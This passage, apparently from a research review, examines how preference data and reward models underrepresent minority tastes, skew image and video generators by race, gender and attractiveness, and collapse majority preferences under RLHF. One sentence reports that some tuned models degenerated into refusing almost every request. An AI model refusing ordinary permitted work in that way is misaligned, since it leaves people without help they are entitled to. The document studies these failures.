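If p, the chance that a single candidate gives a traditional answer, were the same for every request, coverage of 15 per cent with four candidates would put p at about 4 per cent. Raters usually see at most four candidates, but reaching 60 per cent coverage would then take 23, and more if some requests almost never produce a traditional answer.

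Adding models helps only if they favor different kinds of answers. If each candidate comes from a randomly chosen model, p becomes the average of the models' values of p, which is still small if all of them rarely give traditional answers. Zhang and colleagues call this shared tendency an algorithmic monoculture. They also found no consistent relation between temperature and coverage, so adding randomness is not a reliable remedy.

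Collecting more votes cannot make up for answers missing from the candidates. In the Bradley-Terry model, choices depend only on differences in reward, so when all the candidates are equally secular, the votes contain no information about how much raters like secular answers.

### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They use a short prompt that asks a single model for four responses "that represent diverse values". Because the model writes all four in one go, the later answers can depend on the earlier ones. For the procrastinating user, one of GPT-4o's answers now recommended a break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested working on it for just five minutes.

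Average coverage rose to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values, although the instruction did not mention either. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did so by default.

The negative correlation can explain only a small part of the rise for traditional values. If the model had given traditional answers as often as before on every request, and had only avoided putting two in the same set, coverage could have risen from 15 to at most 22 per cent. The instruction must therefore also have made traditional answers much more common. This makes the method more useful for finding out what people like, but the mix of candidates now depends on how a model interprets "diverse values", rather than on the model's ordinary behaviour or the number of people who hold each view.

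### Whether models can learn a taste from such data

To test whether better candidates lead to better learning, Zhang and colleagues used the opening prompts from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset focused on conversations about values. The candidates came from three sources: repeated sampling from one Llama model, negatively correlated sampling from the same model, and PRISM's original answers from 21 older models. The GPT-4o judge then simulated a rater with a single preference, picking, for example, the most traditional answer in each set.

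They trained models on these choices by four methods:

- Prompt steering leaves the model unchanged and puts ten example prompts, each with its chosen answer, into its instructions.
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the chosen answers over the rejected ones.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several new answers, scores them with the judge, and reinforces those that beat the group's average.

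DPO and GRPO both started from the SFT model. The table shows how often the judge found the adapted model's answers more traditional, or more survival-oriented, than the original model's. A result of 50 per cent means no change.

| Taste to learn | Method | One model, resampled | 21 models | Negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Traditional | SFT | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
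| Traditional | DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Traditional | GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival | Prompt steering | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
| Survival | SFT | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Survival | DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival | GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

These figures are for the larger of two Llama models. Across both models and all four values, negatively correlated candidates gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was prompt steering of the smaller model towards survival values, where the 21 models did better. The method helped with the values that models already favour as well as with minority tastes.

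The GRPO results partly reflect differences in the KL penalty. When trained on temperature-sampled candidates, some models collapsed into refusing requests or answering "no" to almost everything, so the researchers strengthened the penalty to prevent this. In the survival runs in the table, it was eight times as strong for the temperature-sampled data as for the negatively correlated data, which left the models trained on temperature-sampled data less room to change. The DPO runs in the table all used the same penalty, so they give a fairer comparison, and they still show a large gap.

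An automated judge made all the choices in this experiment. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it scored 85.8 per cent for the traditional dimension and 78.3 per cent for the survival dimension. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so a method that fails has failed to learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are. This is a good defence of the negative result, but it doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the adapted models. A model could learn the judge's idea of a traditional answer and still strike those people as a caricature. Each training run also used only one set of preferences. When raters disagree, the outcome also depends on the rule for combining their votes.

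### The released dataset

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66 per cent are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest are in English. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, almost all in English. Community Alignment's annotators held conversations of two to four turns and picked one of four answers at each turn. All four answers came from negatively correlated sampling, except in the first turn, when one was Llama's default. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44 per cent of the comparisons.

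In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. PRISM and HH-RLHF, an older dataset from the AI company Anthropic, have one annotator per prompt. As described earlier, pooled votes look the same whether everyone leans mildly one way or a minority firmly disagrees. Having many judgments per prompt and per person can help distinguish these cases, because if the same people repeatedly take the minority side, their disagreement is more than noise.

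However, the shared prompts leave out some of the subjects people disagree about most. Llama generated the first drafts and was instructed to avoid politics, physical health and human rights, among other topics. Annotators could raise politics or religion in their own prompts, but those prompts don't show how other people would have judged the same answers.

The annotators are not representative of their countries' populations. All needed some English to follow the instructions. In India 69 per cent were men, and in the United States 77 per cent had completed post-secondary education. People over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. The researchers provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

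### Tastes that the candidates still miss

Zhang and colleagues chose their value dimensions after a pilot study in which about 200 people per country voted on prepared answers and wrote some of their own. They acknowledge that the pilot may have missed other dimensions. Their result is therefore best read as a lower bound on what ordinary candidate responses leave out. If those responses miss two of the best-known differences in human values, they probably miss less familiar ones too. It is less certain that negatively correlated sampling recovers the less familiar ones.

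*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its candidate answers differ, from those its annotators express. The researchers trained a network to find recurring differences between paired answers without fixing a list of values in advance. PRISM's answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Community Alignment's differ more in content and values, as intended, but are fairly uniform in style, so the dataset is a poor source for learning about people with unusual tastes in how an answer sounds. Smitha Milli also worked on the Community Alignment paper, so this is not an independent check.

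The candidates also vary little in how far they agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far answers in three datasets validate what the user has said. The two answers were equally agreeable in 69.8 per cent of pairs in Community Alignment, compared with 39.6 per cent in HH-RLHF. When they differed, annotators chose the more agreeable one about 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment and 59 per cent in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this reflects who the annotators are, what they see and what the instructions ask of them. A developer could easily mistake such an effect for a general human preference.

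Another approach is to derive the dimensions from the answers themselves. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model list reasons for choosing one answer over another and condense them into 15 dimensions. These captured only about 6 per cent of the variation among chatbot answers, compared with 14 to 17 per cent for moral dilemmas, films and wines. This suggests that two dimensions describe only a small part of how chatbot answers differ. The figure doesn't measure how many tastes a short list leaves out, because much of the remaining variation may be differences in wording that nobody cares about.

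Annotators may still reject a view that is among the candidates. Movva and colleagues found that an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning in Community Alignment by 34 percentage points. The annotators may have disliked environmental values, or only unrequested environmental advice, which an instruction to show diverse values could easily produce. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimated the preferences of 2,387 of the annotators and compared several rules for combining those preferences. Under three of the rules, some annotators ended up worse off than if the model had picked answers at random.

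## Image and video reward models: which people they score highest

If a reward model consistently scores some kinds of people higher, a generator tuned to raise that score will depict those people more often. *Bias at the End of the Score* tests image reward models for this effect, and *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces it from preference datasets to video generators. Both audits mainly study depiction, but the scores they examine come from particular people's choices.

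### Whose choices trained the models

PickScore was trained on hobbyists' choices between images. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app for generating images and advertised it on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one. The training set holds 583,747 comparisons by 4,375 users, an average of 133 each. The researchers gave less weight to each comparison from a prompt with many comparisons, so that no prompt would dominate. They didn't do the same for users, so someone who wrote many prompts had more influence than someone who wrote few.

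Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained ImageReward on the judgements of annotators hired through a data-labelling company and instructed with written guidelines. Most had at least a college education. They rated images for fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, and then ranked them. The prompts and images came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of what users had typed into an image generator and what it produced.

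Xu and colleagues say ImageReward should help correct several faults, including styles that depart from "average or mainstream human preference". Yet two of their annotators agreed on which image was better only 65.3 per cent of the time. That figure alone doesn't show whether the annotators had firm but different tastes or shared one taste and applied it inconsistently. Xu and colleagues also tested ImageReward only on prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, so its reported accuracy of 65.1 per cent may not hold for the other annotators.

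According to *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators, the dataset for version 2 of the Human Preference Score (HPS) has about 798,000 choices over 434,000 pairs of images. Its prompts also came from DiffusionDB, but *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that the compilers first had ChatGPT clean them up, which made them less sexual.

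| | PickScore | ImageReward | HPS (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Web app users | Hired, trained annotators | Annotators |
| Prompts | The raters' own | DiffusionDB | DiffusionDB, edited by ChatGPT |
| Basis for choosing | Personal preference | Match to prompt, fidelity, harmlessness | Image quality first, then match to prompt |
| Starting model | CLIP | BLIP, another image-text model | CLIP |

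### Raising the score by changing only the noise

The image generators in *Bias at the End of the Score* turn random noise into a picture in one step. With the prompt fixed, each noise pattern always gives the same picture. The researchers froze three such generators and used a method called ReNO to search for noise that gives a higher-scoring picture. At each of 100 steps, the method computes how a small change in the noise would change the score, and then moves the noise in the direction that raises it:

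new noise = old noise + η × gradient of [K(noise) + λ × R(picture, prompt)].

Here R is the reward, λ sets its strength and direction, η is the step size, and K is a term that regularises the noise. The generator never changes, so the test shows where a reward model pushes pictures that the generator can already make.

As a baseline, the researchers ran the same search with an untrained reward that depends only on how much fine detail a picture contains, calculated in the way JPEG compression does. If the search itself altered people's apparent race or removed their clothes, this baseline should do so too. The control is imperfect because the researchers describe the reward as favouring fine detail in the main text but penalising it in the appendix, and they accept that it may still favour some visual features. They did not subtract the baseline's effect from the percentages they highlight.

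The test for sexualisation used prompts for full-body photos of men and women of six ethnicities in 35 everyday situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike. A classifier graded the pictures before and after the search, and any grade above "neutral" counted as sexualised. PickScore caused the largest overall increase of any reward tested, raising the sexualised share by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Such classifiers may flag women's bodies more readily than men's, so the researchers also measured bare skin as a share of the visible person. That share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

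Sexual prompts in Pick-a-Pic are a likely cause. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who generated sexual content and blocked a list of phrases, but acknowledge that some sexual prompts and images remained. Users who asked for a sexual image could reasonably pick the more explicit result, but PickScore seems to favor explicit images for other prompts too, such as a woman holding a book. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs* also found that tuning with PickScore produced more sexual images than tuning with HPS, even on innocuous prompts.

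### How faces become White

For race, the researchers used prompts that mention only an occupation, such as "photo of a doctor". The generators rarely produce varied people from such prompts, so the researchers first had to find noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman from the doctor prompt. They attempted this for every combination of four racial groups, two genders and 15 occupations, then started the search for higher scores from the noise they had found.

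To label the people, they used the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits of people who reported their own race and gender. They averaged the CLIP embeddings of the portraits in each group and gave each generated picture the label of the group with the nearest average.

HPS and ImageReward each turned more than 80 per cent of the images labelled Black into images labelled White. Of all images that started as non-White, 89.2 per cent became White with HPS, 76.1 per cent with ImageReward and 36.2 per cent with CLIP. White subjects nearly always stayed White. More than 39 per cent of the images labelled female became male with ImageReward, and more than 26 per cent did with CLIP.

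The researchers had searched hard for noise that produced a person the generator would seldom draw, so almost any disturbance might bring back its usual White doctor. To test whether the direction of the search mattered, they also ran it in reverse, lowering the score. Disturbance alone would have made people White in both directions. In the reversed search, however, Black, Latino and Asian subjects kept their labels more often, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other subjects became Black.

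These percentages don't show how strongly HPS favours White faces, because even a tiny but consistent advantage could be enough for the noise search to change most pictures to show White faces. The search keeps raising the score as far as it can, much like tuning with a very small beta. In a single selection from a very large set, by contrast, a reward gap of 0.1, a tenth of the one in the earlier worked example, would cut style B only from 20 to 18.4 per cent.

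### Scoring matched pictures

The researchers then looked at the scores directly, using three existing sets of pictures in which the people differ in race or gender while the rest stays roughly the same. One set shows synthetic faces, and the other two show people at work or in other everyday scenes. For each reward model, set and prompt, they fitted the equation

score ≈ β0 + β1 × race + β2 × gender + β3 × (race × gender),

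so that β2, for example, estimates how much the score changes with gender.

HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest. They did so even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person, so the ranking doesn't depend on the prompt being flattering. This fits the results of the noise search, but rankings can look consistent even when the differences in score are tiny. VQAScore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture matches the prompt, instead ranked White people above Black people for flattering prompts and below them for unflattering ones.

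Gender affected scores most when the prompt named an occupation. On average, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps named occupations. Faces tended to score higher for jobs that American labour statistics show are held mostly by people of the same gender. Exceptions were common only in men's favour, with men's faces often scoring higher even for jobs held mostly by women. The effect was weaker in the image set that showed people in uniform or at a workplace, where the picture gives evidence of the job.

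Selecting images by such scores can make a generator's output more skewed than reality, even if a developer might defend the scores as realistic. Suppose that 90 per cent of nurses are women and that a generator already draws 90 per cent of its nurses as women. If pictures of female nurses have a reward 0.5 higher, the exponential tilt raises the share to 93.7 per cent, and further rounds would raise it again. To keep the share at 90 per cent, the reward would have to score male and female nurses equally.

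In these tests, pictures meant to differ only in race or gender also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and any of these differences may affect a reward model's score.

### From preference data to tuned video

Cai and colleagues compared the choices in two preference datasets, the reward models trained on such choices, and a video generator tuned with those reward models. They built their prompts around 42 verbs, as in "a person is baking cookies", and some also named one of seven ethnic groups. Three vision-language models labelled the gender and ethnicity of the main character in 16 frames of each video, and the majority label counted.

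They used four measures for the videos:

- The gender score is (men − women) / (men + women). It runs from −1, when all the characters are women, to 1, when all are men.
- The ethnic deviation is a group's share of the videos minus one-seventh, its share if all seven groups were equally common.
- Simpson's index is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, which is the probability that two randomly drawn videos show people from different groups.
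- Temporal stability is the percentage of a video's frames whose label matches the label of the video as a whole.

For reward models, they replaced the gender score with a gap in reward. They had an image generator draw men and women doing the same things and scored the images against prompts that mentioned only a "person". They then subtracted the women's average score from the men's and expressed the gap in standard deviations of the scores. The table shows the gender results at all three stages and the share of White people in the final videos. The two video columns are calculated from the paper's figures. The first row gives CLIP's reward gap and the results for the untuned generator's videos.

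| Reward model | Gender chosen more often in the data | Reward gap, men minus women | Men in the videos | White people in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.07 | 90% | 89% |
| HPS 2.0 | Men, for 18 of 26 verbs | +0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPS 2.1 | Data unreleased | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | Women, for 11 of 18 verbs | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit and amplify the biases in preference data, and that tuning passes these biases on to the video generator. For gender, only HPS 2.0 shows this pattern at every stage. Its gender gap differs from CLIP's by a large and statistically significant amount, while the average gaps of HPS 2.1 and PickScore do not differ significantly from CLIP's. Tuning with HPS 2.1 or PickScore made the videos more balanced, because the untuned generator produced men nine times out of ten.

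The evidence from the datasets is also weak. If raters had no preference about gender, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 8 about 8 per cent of the time. Cai and colleagues also report a strong preference for White people, on the grounds that they make up 43 per cent of one dataset and 40 per cent of the other. These shares show a preference only if White people are less common among the rejected images, since the generators may have drawn many White people in the first place.

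The ethnicity results for the tuned videos need correcting. Cai and colleagues report that tuning with either version of HPS greatly reduced the over-representation of White people. By their definition, the ethnic deviation can't fall below −0.14, yet their main results contain values as low as −0.43. The values are consistent if the researchers instead subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared in each model's videos. They would then have subtracted a quarter for the untuned generator, which showed four groups, and a half after tuning with HPS, when only two appeared. Adding these amounts back gives the shares in the table, which hardly change with tuning. The main loss was among groups that were already rare. After tuning with HPS, prompts for "a person" produced almost only White and Middle Eastern people. Simpson's index did not change significantly with any of the reward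 models.

Tuning also made characters look more consistent within each video. After tuning with HPS 2.0, 98 per cent of videos had the same gender label in every frame, up from 88.5 per cent. Cai and colleagues worry that this consistency makes stereotypes look more natural, though it also improves the quality of the video.

### Reversing the reward data

Cai and colleagues then tested whether changing the preference data would change the outcome. They made 2.94 million pairs of images, each matching a man with a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. One dataset always labeled the image of the man as preferred, and the other always labeled the image of the woman. Each dataset also included about 538,000 pairs of images without faces. They trained a reward model on each dataset and used each model to tune the video generator.

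The reward gap was +1.53 with the data that favoured men and −0.74 with the data that favoured women. The first reward model raised the proportion of men in the videos from 90 to 98 per cent, and the second lowered it to 65 per cent. This is the clearest causal evidence in either audit, because the image pairs were the same and only the recorded choices differed. The generator's original bias towards men still mattered, since men remained the majority even when every recorded choice favoured the woman.

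The experiment also shows that a reward gap is a poor predictor of the result of tuning. HPS 2.1 has a gap of only −0.10, yet tuning with it lowered the proportion of men to 61 per cent, further than tuning with the reward model trained to favour women. Its scores must have depended on something that the gap doesn't capture, such as features of faces or lighting that happen to be more common in videos of women. Tuning with HPS 2.1 doesn't always reduce the proportion of men. T2V-Turbo, a published video generator tuned with HPS 2.1 and two other reward models, generated more men than it did before tuning.

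Cai and colleagues suggest using a reward biased in the opposite direction from the generator, since a neutral one would leave the existing imbalance in place. They add that the people affected should help decide what counts as fair representation.

### Four possible causes

A biased score could come from raters' tastes, the images they saw, the model developers started with, or errors in labelling race and gender. The audits can only partly separate these causes.

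PickScore and HPS both began as CLIP, but HPS had a much stronger effect on race, so the starting model can't be the whole explanation. ImageReward began as BLIP, yet its results resemble those of HPS. HPS and ImageReward both used prompts from DiffusionDB and annotators who ranked images partly on technical quality. This suggests that the preference data contributed to the effect, but doesn't show whether the raters or the images were responsible.

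Differences in image quality could produce a racial bias in a reward model even if no rater has a racial preference. Suppose a generator draws White faces without visible flaws 90 per cent of the time and Black faces 70 per cent of the time, and raters care only about flaws. When raters compare a White face with a Black face, only the White face will be flawless 27 per cent of the time, and only the Black face 7 per cent. If raters choose at random in the remaining cases, they will choose the White face 60 per cent of the time overall. A reward model that detects flaws poorly may then learn to give White faces a reward about 0.4 higher.

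Real photographs can rule this out. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photos. They tended to rank the real photo with the face they found more attractive above the other, even when told to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

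Reward models also tend to score attractive faces higher. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial features, one at a time, in photos of celebrities. Attractiveness was the feature that correlated most strongly with scores from PickScore (0.64) and HPS 2.1 (0.68). It was not among the top five for CLIP, which suggests that the tendency comes from preference training. The correlation was weaker for ImageReward (0.30), whose instructions to raters were the least concerned with taste. The edits may have changed more than attractiveness, but HPSv3 also gave higher scores to attractive faces in two sets of unedited photos.

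Attractiveness may also explain some of the demographic effects. Mannering and colleagues ran the noise search with HPS 2.1 on 300 pictures of faces. The search changed 61 faces from male to female and only three from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. When they tuned a generator of celebrity faces with PickScore, non-White faces often became White. Users who want an ordinary face, whatever group it belongs to, also lose influence over the result. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the search raised the average attractiveness of one generator's faces from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

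Mannering and colleagues reduced the bias by adjusting scores for predicted attractiveness. For one generator, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and the HPSv3 score from 0.33 to 0.09. But the adjustment depends on a second model to predict attractiveness, and that model was trained on other people's ratings of faces.

Labelling errors affect the findings on race more than those on gender. When Cai and colleagues had people check 400 videos, the majority judgement matched the software's gender label in 99 per cent of cases and its ethnicity label in 83 per cent. With that error rate, the differences of a few points in the share of White people are too small to interpret. *Bias at the End of the Score* reports much larger changes, but its labels come from CLIP embeddings, which may shift when the search alters a picture's lighting or smooths the skin. The paper also tried classifying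 by skin tone, but lighting distorted those results too. Human labels for a sample of pictures before and after the search would give a firmer estimate.

Neither audit shows whose tastes the scores reflect. Pick-a-Pic could help, because it records which anonymous user made each choice. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses these identifiers to learn separate preferences for the 631 users with the most comparisons. The same records could show whether PickScore's sexualised images reflect the tastes of many users or of a few very active ones.

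## Language models trained on majority preferences: preference collapse

Tuned language models often give the majority's opinion far more often than people hold it. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this problem would remain even with a perfect reward model. Researchers have usually blamed flaws in the reward model, which may reduce many people's preferences to one number or overfit a small set of comparisons. The paper analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for tuning with a reward model and a KL penalty. In the extreme case, which the paper calls preference collapse, minority preferences have almost no effect on the tuned model's output.

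### What happens to a 70/30 split

Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, the model can answer "coffee" or "tea", and 70 per cent of people prefer the coffee answer. An accurate reward model scores coffee 0.85 higher than tea, because ln(70/30) is the gap that produces a 70/30 split under Bradley-Terry choice. For the best possible tuned model,

odds of coffee = starting odds × (70/30)^(1/beta).

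| Starting model, coffee/tea | Beta | Tea after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 30% |
| 50/50 | 0.5 | 15.5% |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| 60/40 | 1 | 22.2% |
| 40/60 | 1 | 39.1% |
| 30/70 | 0.5 | 30% |

A beta below 1 exaggerates the majority's lead. The starting model's biases also carry over and can help or hurt the minority. In the last row, the two distortions cancel out only because the starting model was biased towards tea as strongly as people favour coffee.

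*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reaches the same formula and reports that developers typically set beta between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, if the starting model favors neither option, a 51 to 49 split in preferences becomes about 98 to 2 in the trained model's outputs.

These figures assume that the reward model estimates the size of each gap correctly. Learned reward models often don't, and Xiao and colleagues accept that dividing by beta may then partly correct the scale. A small beta therefore doesn't prove that preference collapse has occurred in any particular model.

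### What causes the collapse

The KL penalty is only partly responsible for the bias that Xiao and colleagues, like Slocum and colleagues, trace to it. Xiao and colleagues themselves prove that without a penalty, the best tuned model would give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if people preferred it by only 51 to 49. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the bias to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes. The penalty protects minority answers, but only weakly at the usual strengths, and it pulls the model towards the starting model's preferences instead of people's. Replacing KL with another measure of distance from the starting model does not remove that pull.

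Actual training can also lose more variety than the formula predicts. When two answers have equal rewards, their ratio at the optimum is the same as in the starting model, whatever beta is. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested such a case in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model had favoured. Unless the starting ratio was already extreme, training removed variety that the optimum would have kept.

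### Deriving a term that matches preferences

Xiao and colleagues ask what a developer would have to add to the reward so that the best tuned model reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. Their condition, preference matching, is that each answer's probability should be

π_i = exp(r_i) / [exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + … + exp(r_k)],

where r_i is the reward of answer i and k is the number of possible answers. In the drinks example this gives 70/30.

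Let R(π) be the unknown extra term, which depends on the probability the model gives an answer. Training maximises the sum over all answers of

π_i × [r_i + R(π_i)],

with the probabilities adding up to one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no gain, so the quantity

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i × R′(π_i)

has the same value for every answer. Preference matching also requires that r_i equal ln(π_i) plus a constant. Substituting this gives

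R(π) + π × R′(π) = −ln(π) + constant.

The left-hand side is the derivative of π × R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −ln(π) + C1 + C2/π.

The two constants don't affect the optimum because, averaged over the model's answers, C1 stays C1 and C2/π becomes k × C2, whatever the probabilities are. The remaining term, −ln(π), averages to the entropy of the model's answers. The developer should therefore maximise average reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy.

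With tea's reward set to zero, always answering "coffee" scores 0.85 on this objective. An even split scores 1.12, an 85/15 split scores 1.14, and a 70/30 split scores the maximum, 1.20. In the same notation, the KL penalty is −beta × ln(π) + beta × ln(starting probability). This penalty meets the condition for all rewards only when beta is 1 and the starting model gives every answer the same probability, which no real language model does.

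The proof assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities and that training finds the optimum. It also applies to individual answers, not to the opinions they express, so an opinion can gain a larger share of the output if it can be worded in more ways. Suppose the model can recommend coffee in one wording and tea in three, and that people prefer the coffee answer to each tea answer by 70 to 30. Preference matching then gives the four answers weights of 7, 3, 3 and 3, so tea makes up 56 per cent of the output.

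### Making it work for text

The number of possible texts also causes a practical problem. Llama-2-7B, one of the two models in the experiments, chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, so almost all possible answers are gibberish, and the entropy term rewards the model for spreading probability over them. When Xiao and colleagues tuned with this term directly, one answer only repeated the word "thank." Perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to the model, rose from about 7 to 2,344 for the smaller model, OPT-1.3B.

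The conditional version applies the entropy term only to answers to which the starting model assigns at least a cut-off probability. Below the cut-off, it applies the ordinary KL penalty with beta set to 1. Among answers above the cut-off, the optimum still matches the reward model's preferences.

Answers that the starting model rarely writes get no such guarantee, and they can end up with a smaller share than under the ordinary penalty. Suppose the starting model gives coffee a probability of 0.5 and tea 0.05, and the cut-off is 0.1. Coffee's weight is then 0.7, while tea's is 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, so tea gets 2.1 per cent of the answers that recommend either drink. Under the ordinary penalty at beta = 1, it would get 4.1 per cent. Xiao and colleagues say that using the starting model to decide which text is natural is somewhat arbitrary. For a minority whose views are scarce in the training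 data, this choice could defeat the method's purpose.

It is also unclear how closely the experiments follow the theorem. They used cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.5, but a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.1 only if the model gives its tokens a typical probability of almost 0.98. Almost no complete answer would pass, so the researchers probably applied the cut-off to single tokens, which the theorem doesn't directly cover.

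### Early results on two small models

Xiao and colleagues used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's older preference dataset, to train reward models and tune the two language models. For each test prompt, they generated two answers and compared the relative probabilities that the language model and the reward model gave them. The preference-matching divergence is the KL divergence between these two pairs of probabilities, averaged over prompts, and zero means a perfect match. The table shows the results at beta = 1, with length in tokens.

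| Method | Llama-2-7B: divergence | Perplexity | Length | OPT-1.3B: divergence | Perplexity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.17 | 6.64 | 89 |
| Cut-off 0.5 | 1.62 | 5.08 | 227 | 0.89 | 6.78 | 241 |
| Cut-off 0.3 | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.97 | 7.94 | 257 |
| Cut-off 0.1 | 1.71 | 10.73 | 256 | 1.10 | 20.82 | 256 |

The conditional method reduced the divergence in every setting tested, but the match remained far from perfect. The headline improvements are 29 per cent for Llama-2-7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B, but the OPT-1.3B figure comes from runs at beta = 0.1. At beta = 1, the best improvement for that model was 24 per cent. The choice of beta matters because these experiments divided the reward by beta, which changes the target as well as the training. If the reward model were accurate, the target at beta = 0.1 would give tea a probability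 of 0.02 per cent, so matching it more closely would not help people who prefer tea.

Entropy fell in every run with the conditional method, although the new term should raise it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the cut-off concentrates the model on likely answers. However, the reported values appear to be averages per token, and the answers were much longer (more than twice as long in most runs), so the entropy of whole answers may have risen. Neither entropy per token nor entropy per answer shows whether the models expressed more opinions.

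The experiments also never compare the models with a population. They use the preferences of a reward model as the target, and that reward model was trained on a dataset with one annotator per prompt. The results support the claim that the method brings a small language model closer to its reward model, but they don't show whether the language model also gets closer to people's preferences.

### Rival methods

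Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning splits the KL penalty into an entropy term and a term that favours text that is likely under the starting model, and weights the two separately. With a weight of 1 on entropy and 0.1 on the other term, a starting model at 60/40 would end up giving tea 29.2 per cent of answers, close to its 30 per cent support. They tuned a version of Mistral-7B, an open model, on HH-RLHF and tested nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising the sampling temperature on all nine pairings, and beat every sampling method they tried on six.

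However, it worked best with less entropy than proportional representation requires, perhaps partly because the ratings are noisy. Raters disagree on 37 per cent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, and Slocum and colleagues say that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority's lead filters out mistakes, much as a majority vote does. But a developer can't tell from the pooled comparisons which disagreements to filter out and which to preserve.

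GX-Chen and colleagues aim for equal shares rather than proportional ones. Their method adjusts the rewards so that every answer above a quality threshold becomes equally likely, which would make the split in the drinks example 50/50 if both answers passed. This suits a search for varied solutions to a problem, but if the goal is to represent people's views, it would give a view held by 1 per cent of people the same share as one held by 99 per cent.

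Another family of methods drops the reward model and trains the language model to win pairwise comparisons against the best possible opponent. If 70 per cent of people prefer one of two answers, the optimal strategy is to give that answer every time. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that changing how wins are scored doesn't generally solve this, because no smooth scoring rule that can be learned from comparisons guarantees an exact match to people's preferences. These methods do mix answers when no single answer beats all the others.

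*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) addresses the problem of counting wordings instead of opinions. The developer chooses a dimension with two opposing poles and sets target shares for stances along it. A language model then identifies the prompts that involve that dimension, and training penalizes missing the target only on those prompts. The shares apply across all these prompts taken together, so the trained model can keep the same stance when someone repeats a question. In two tests on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the method moved stances closer to the target while the model also learned a rewarded preference on another dimension. The method still requires someone to choose the dimensions and the shares.

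*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains models to match measured human opinion, using data on people's values, and reports that few researchers have trained models this way. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) predicts the spread of opinion without retraining, by having a model write out the perspectives of different kinds of people. Across four open models and two benchmarks, its error was 8 to 26 per cent lower than that of an earlier method that also used no opinion data.

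### Measurements on newer models

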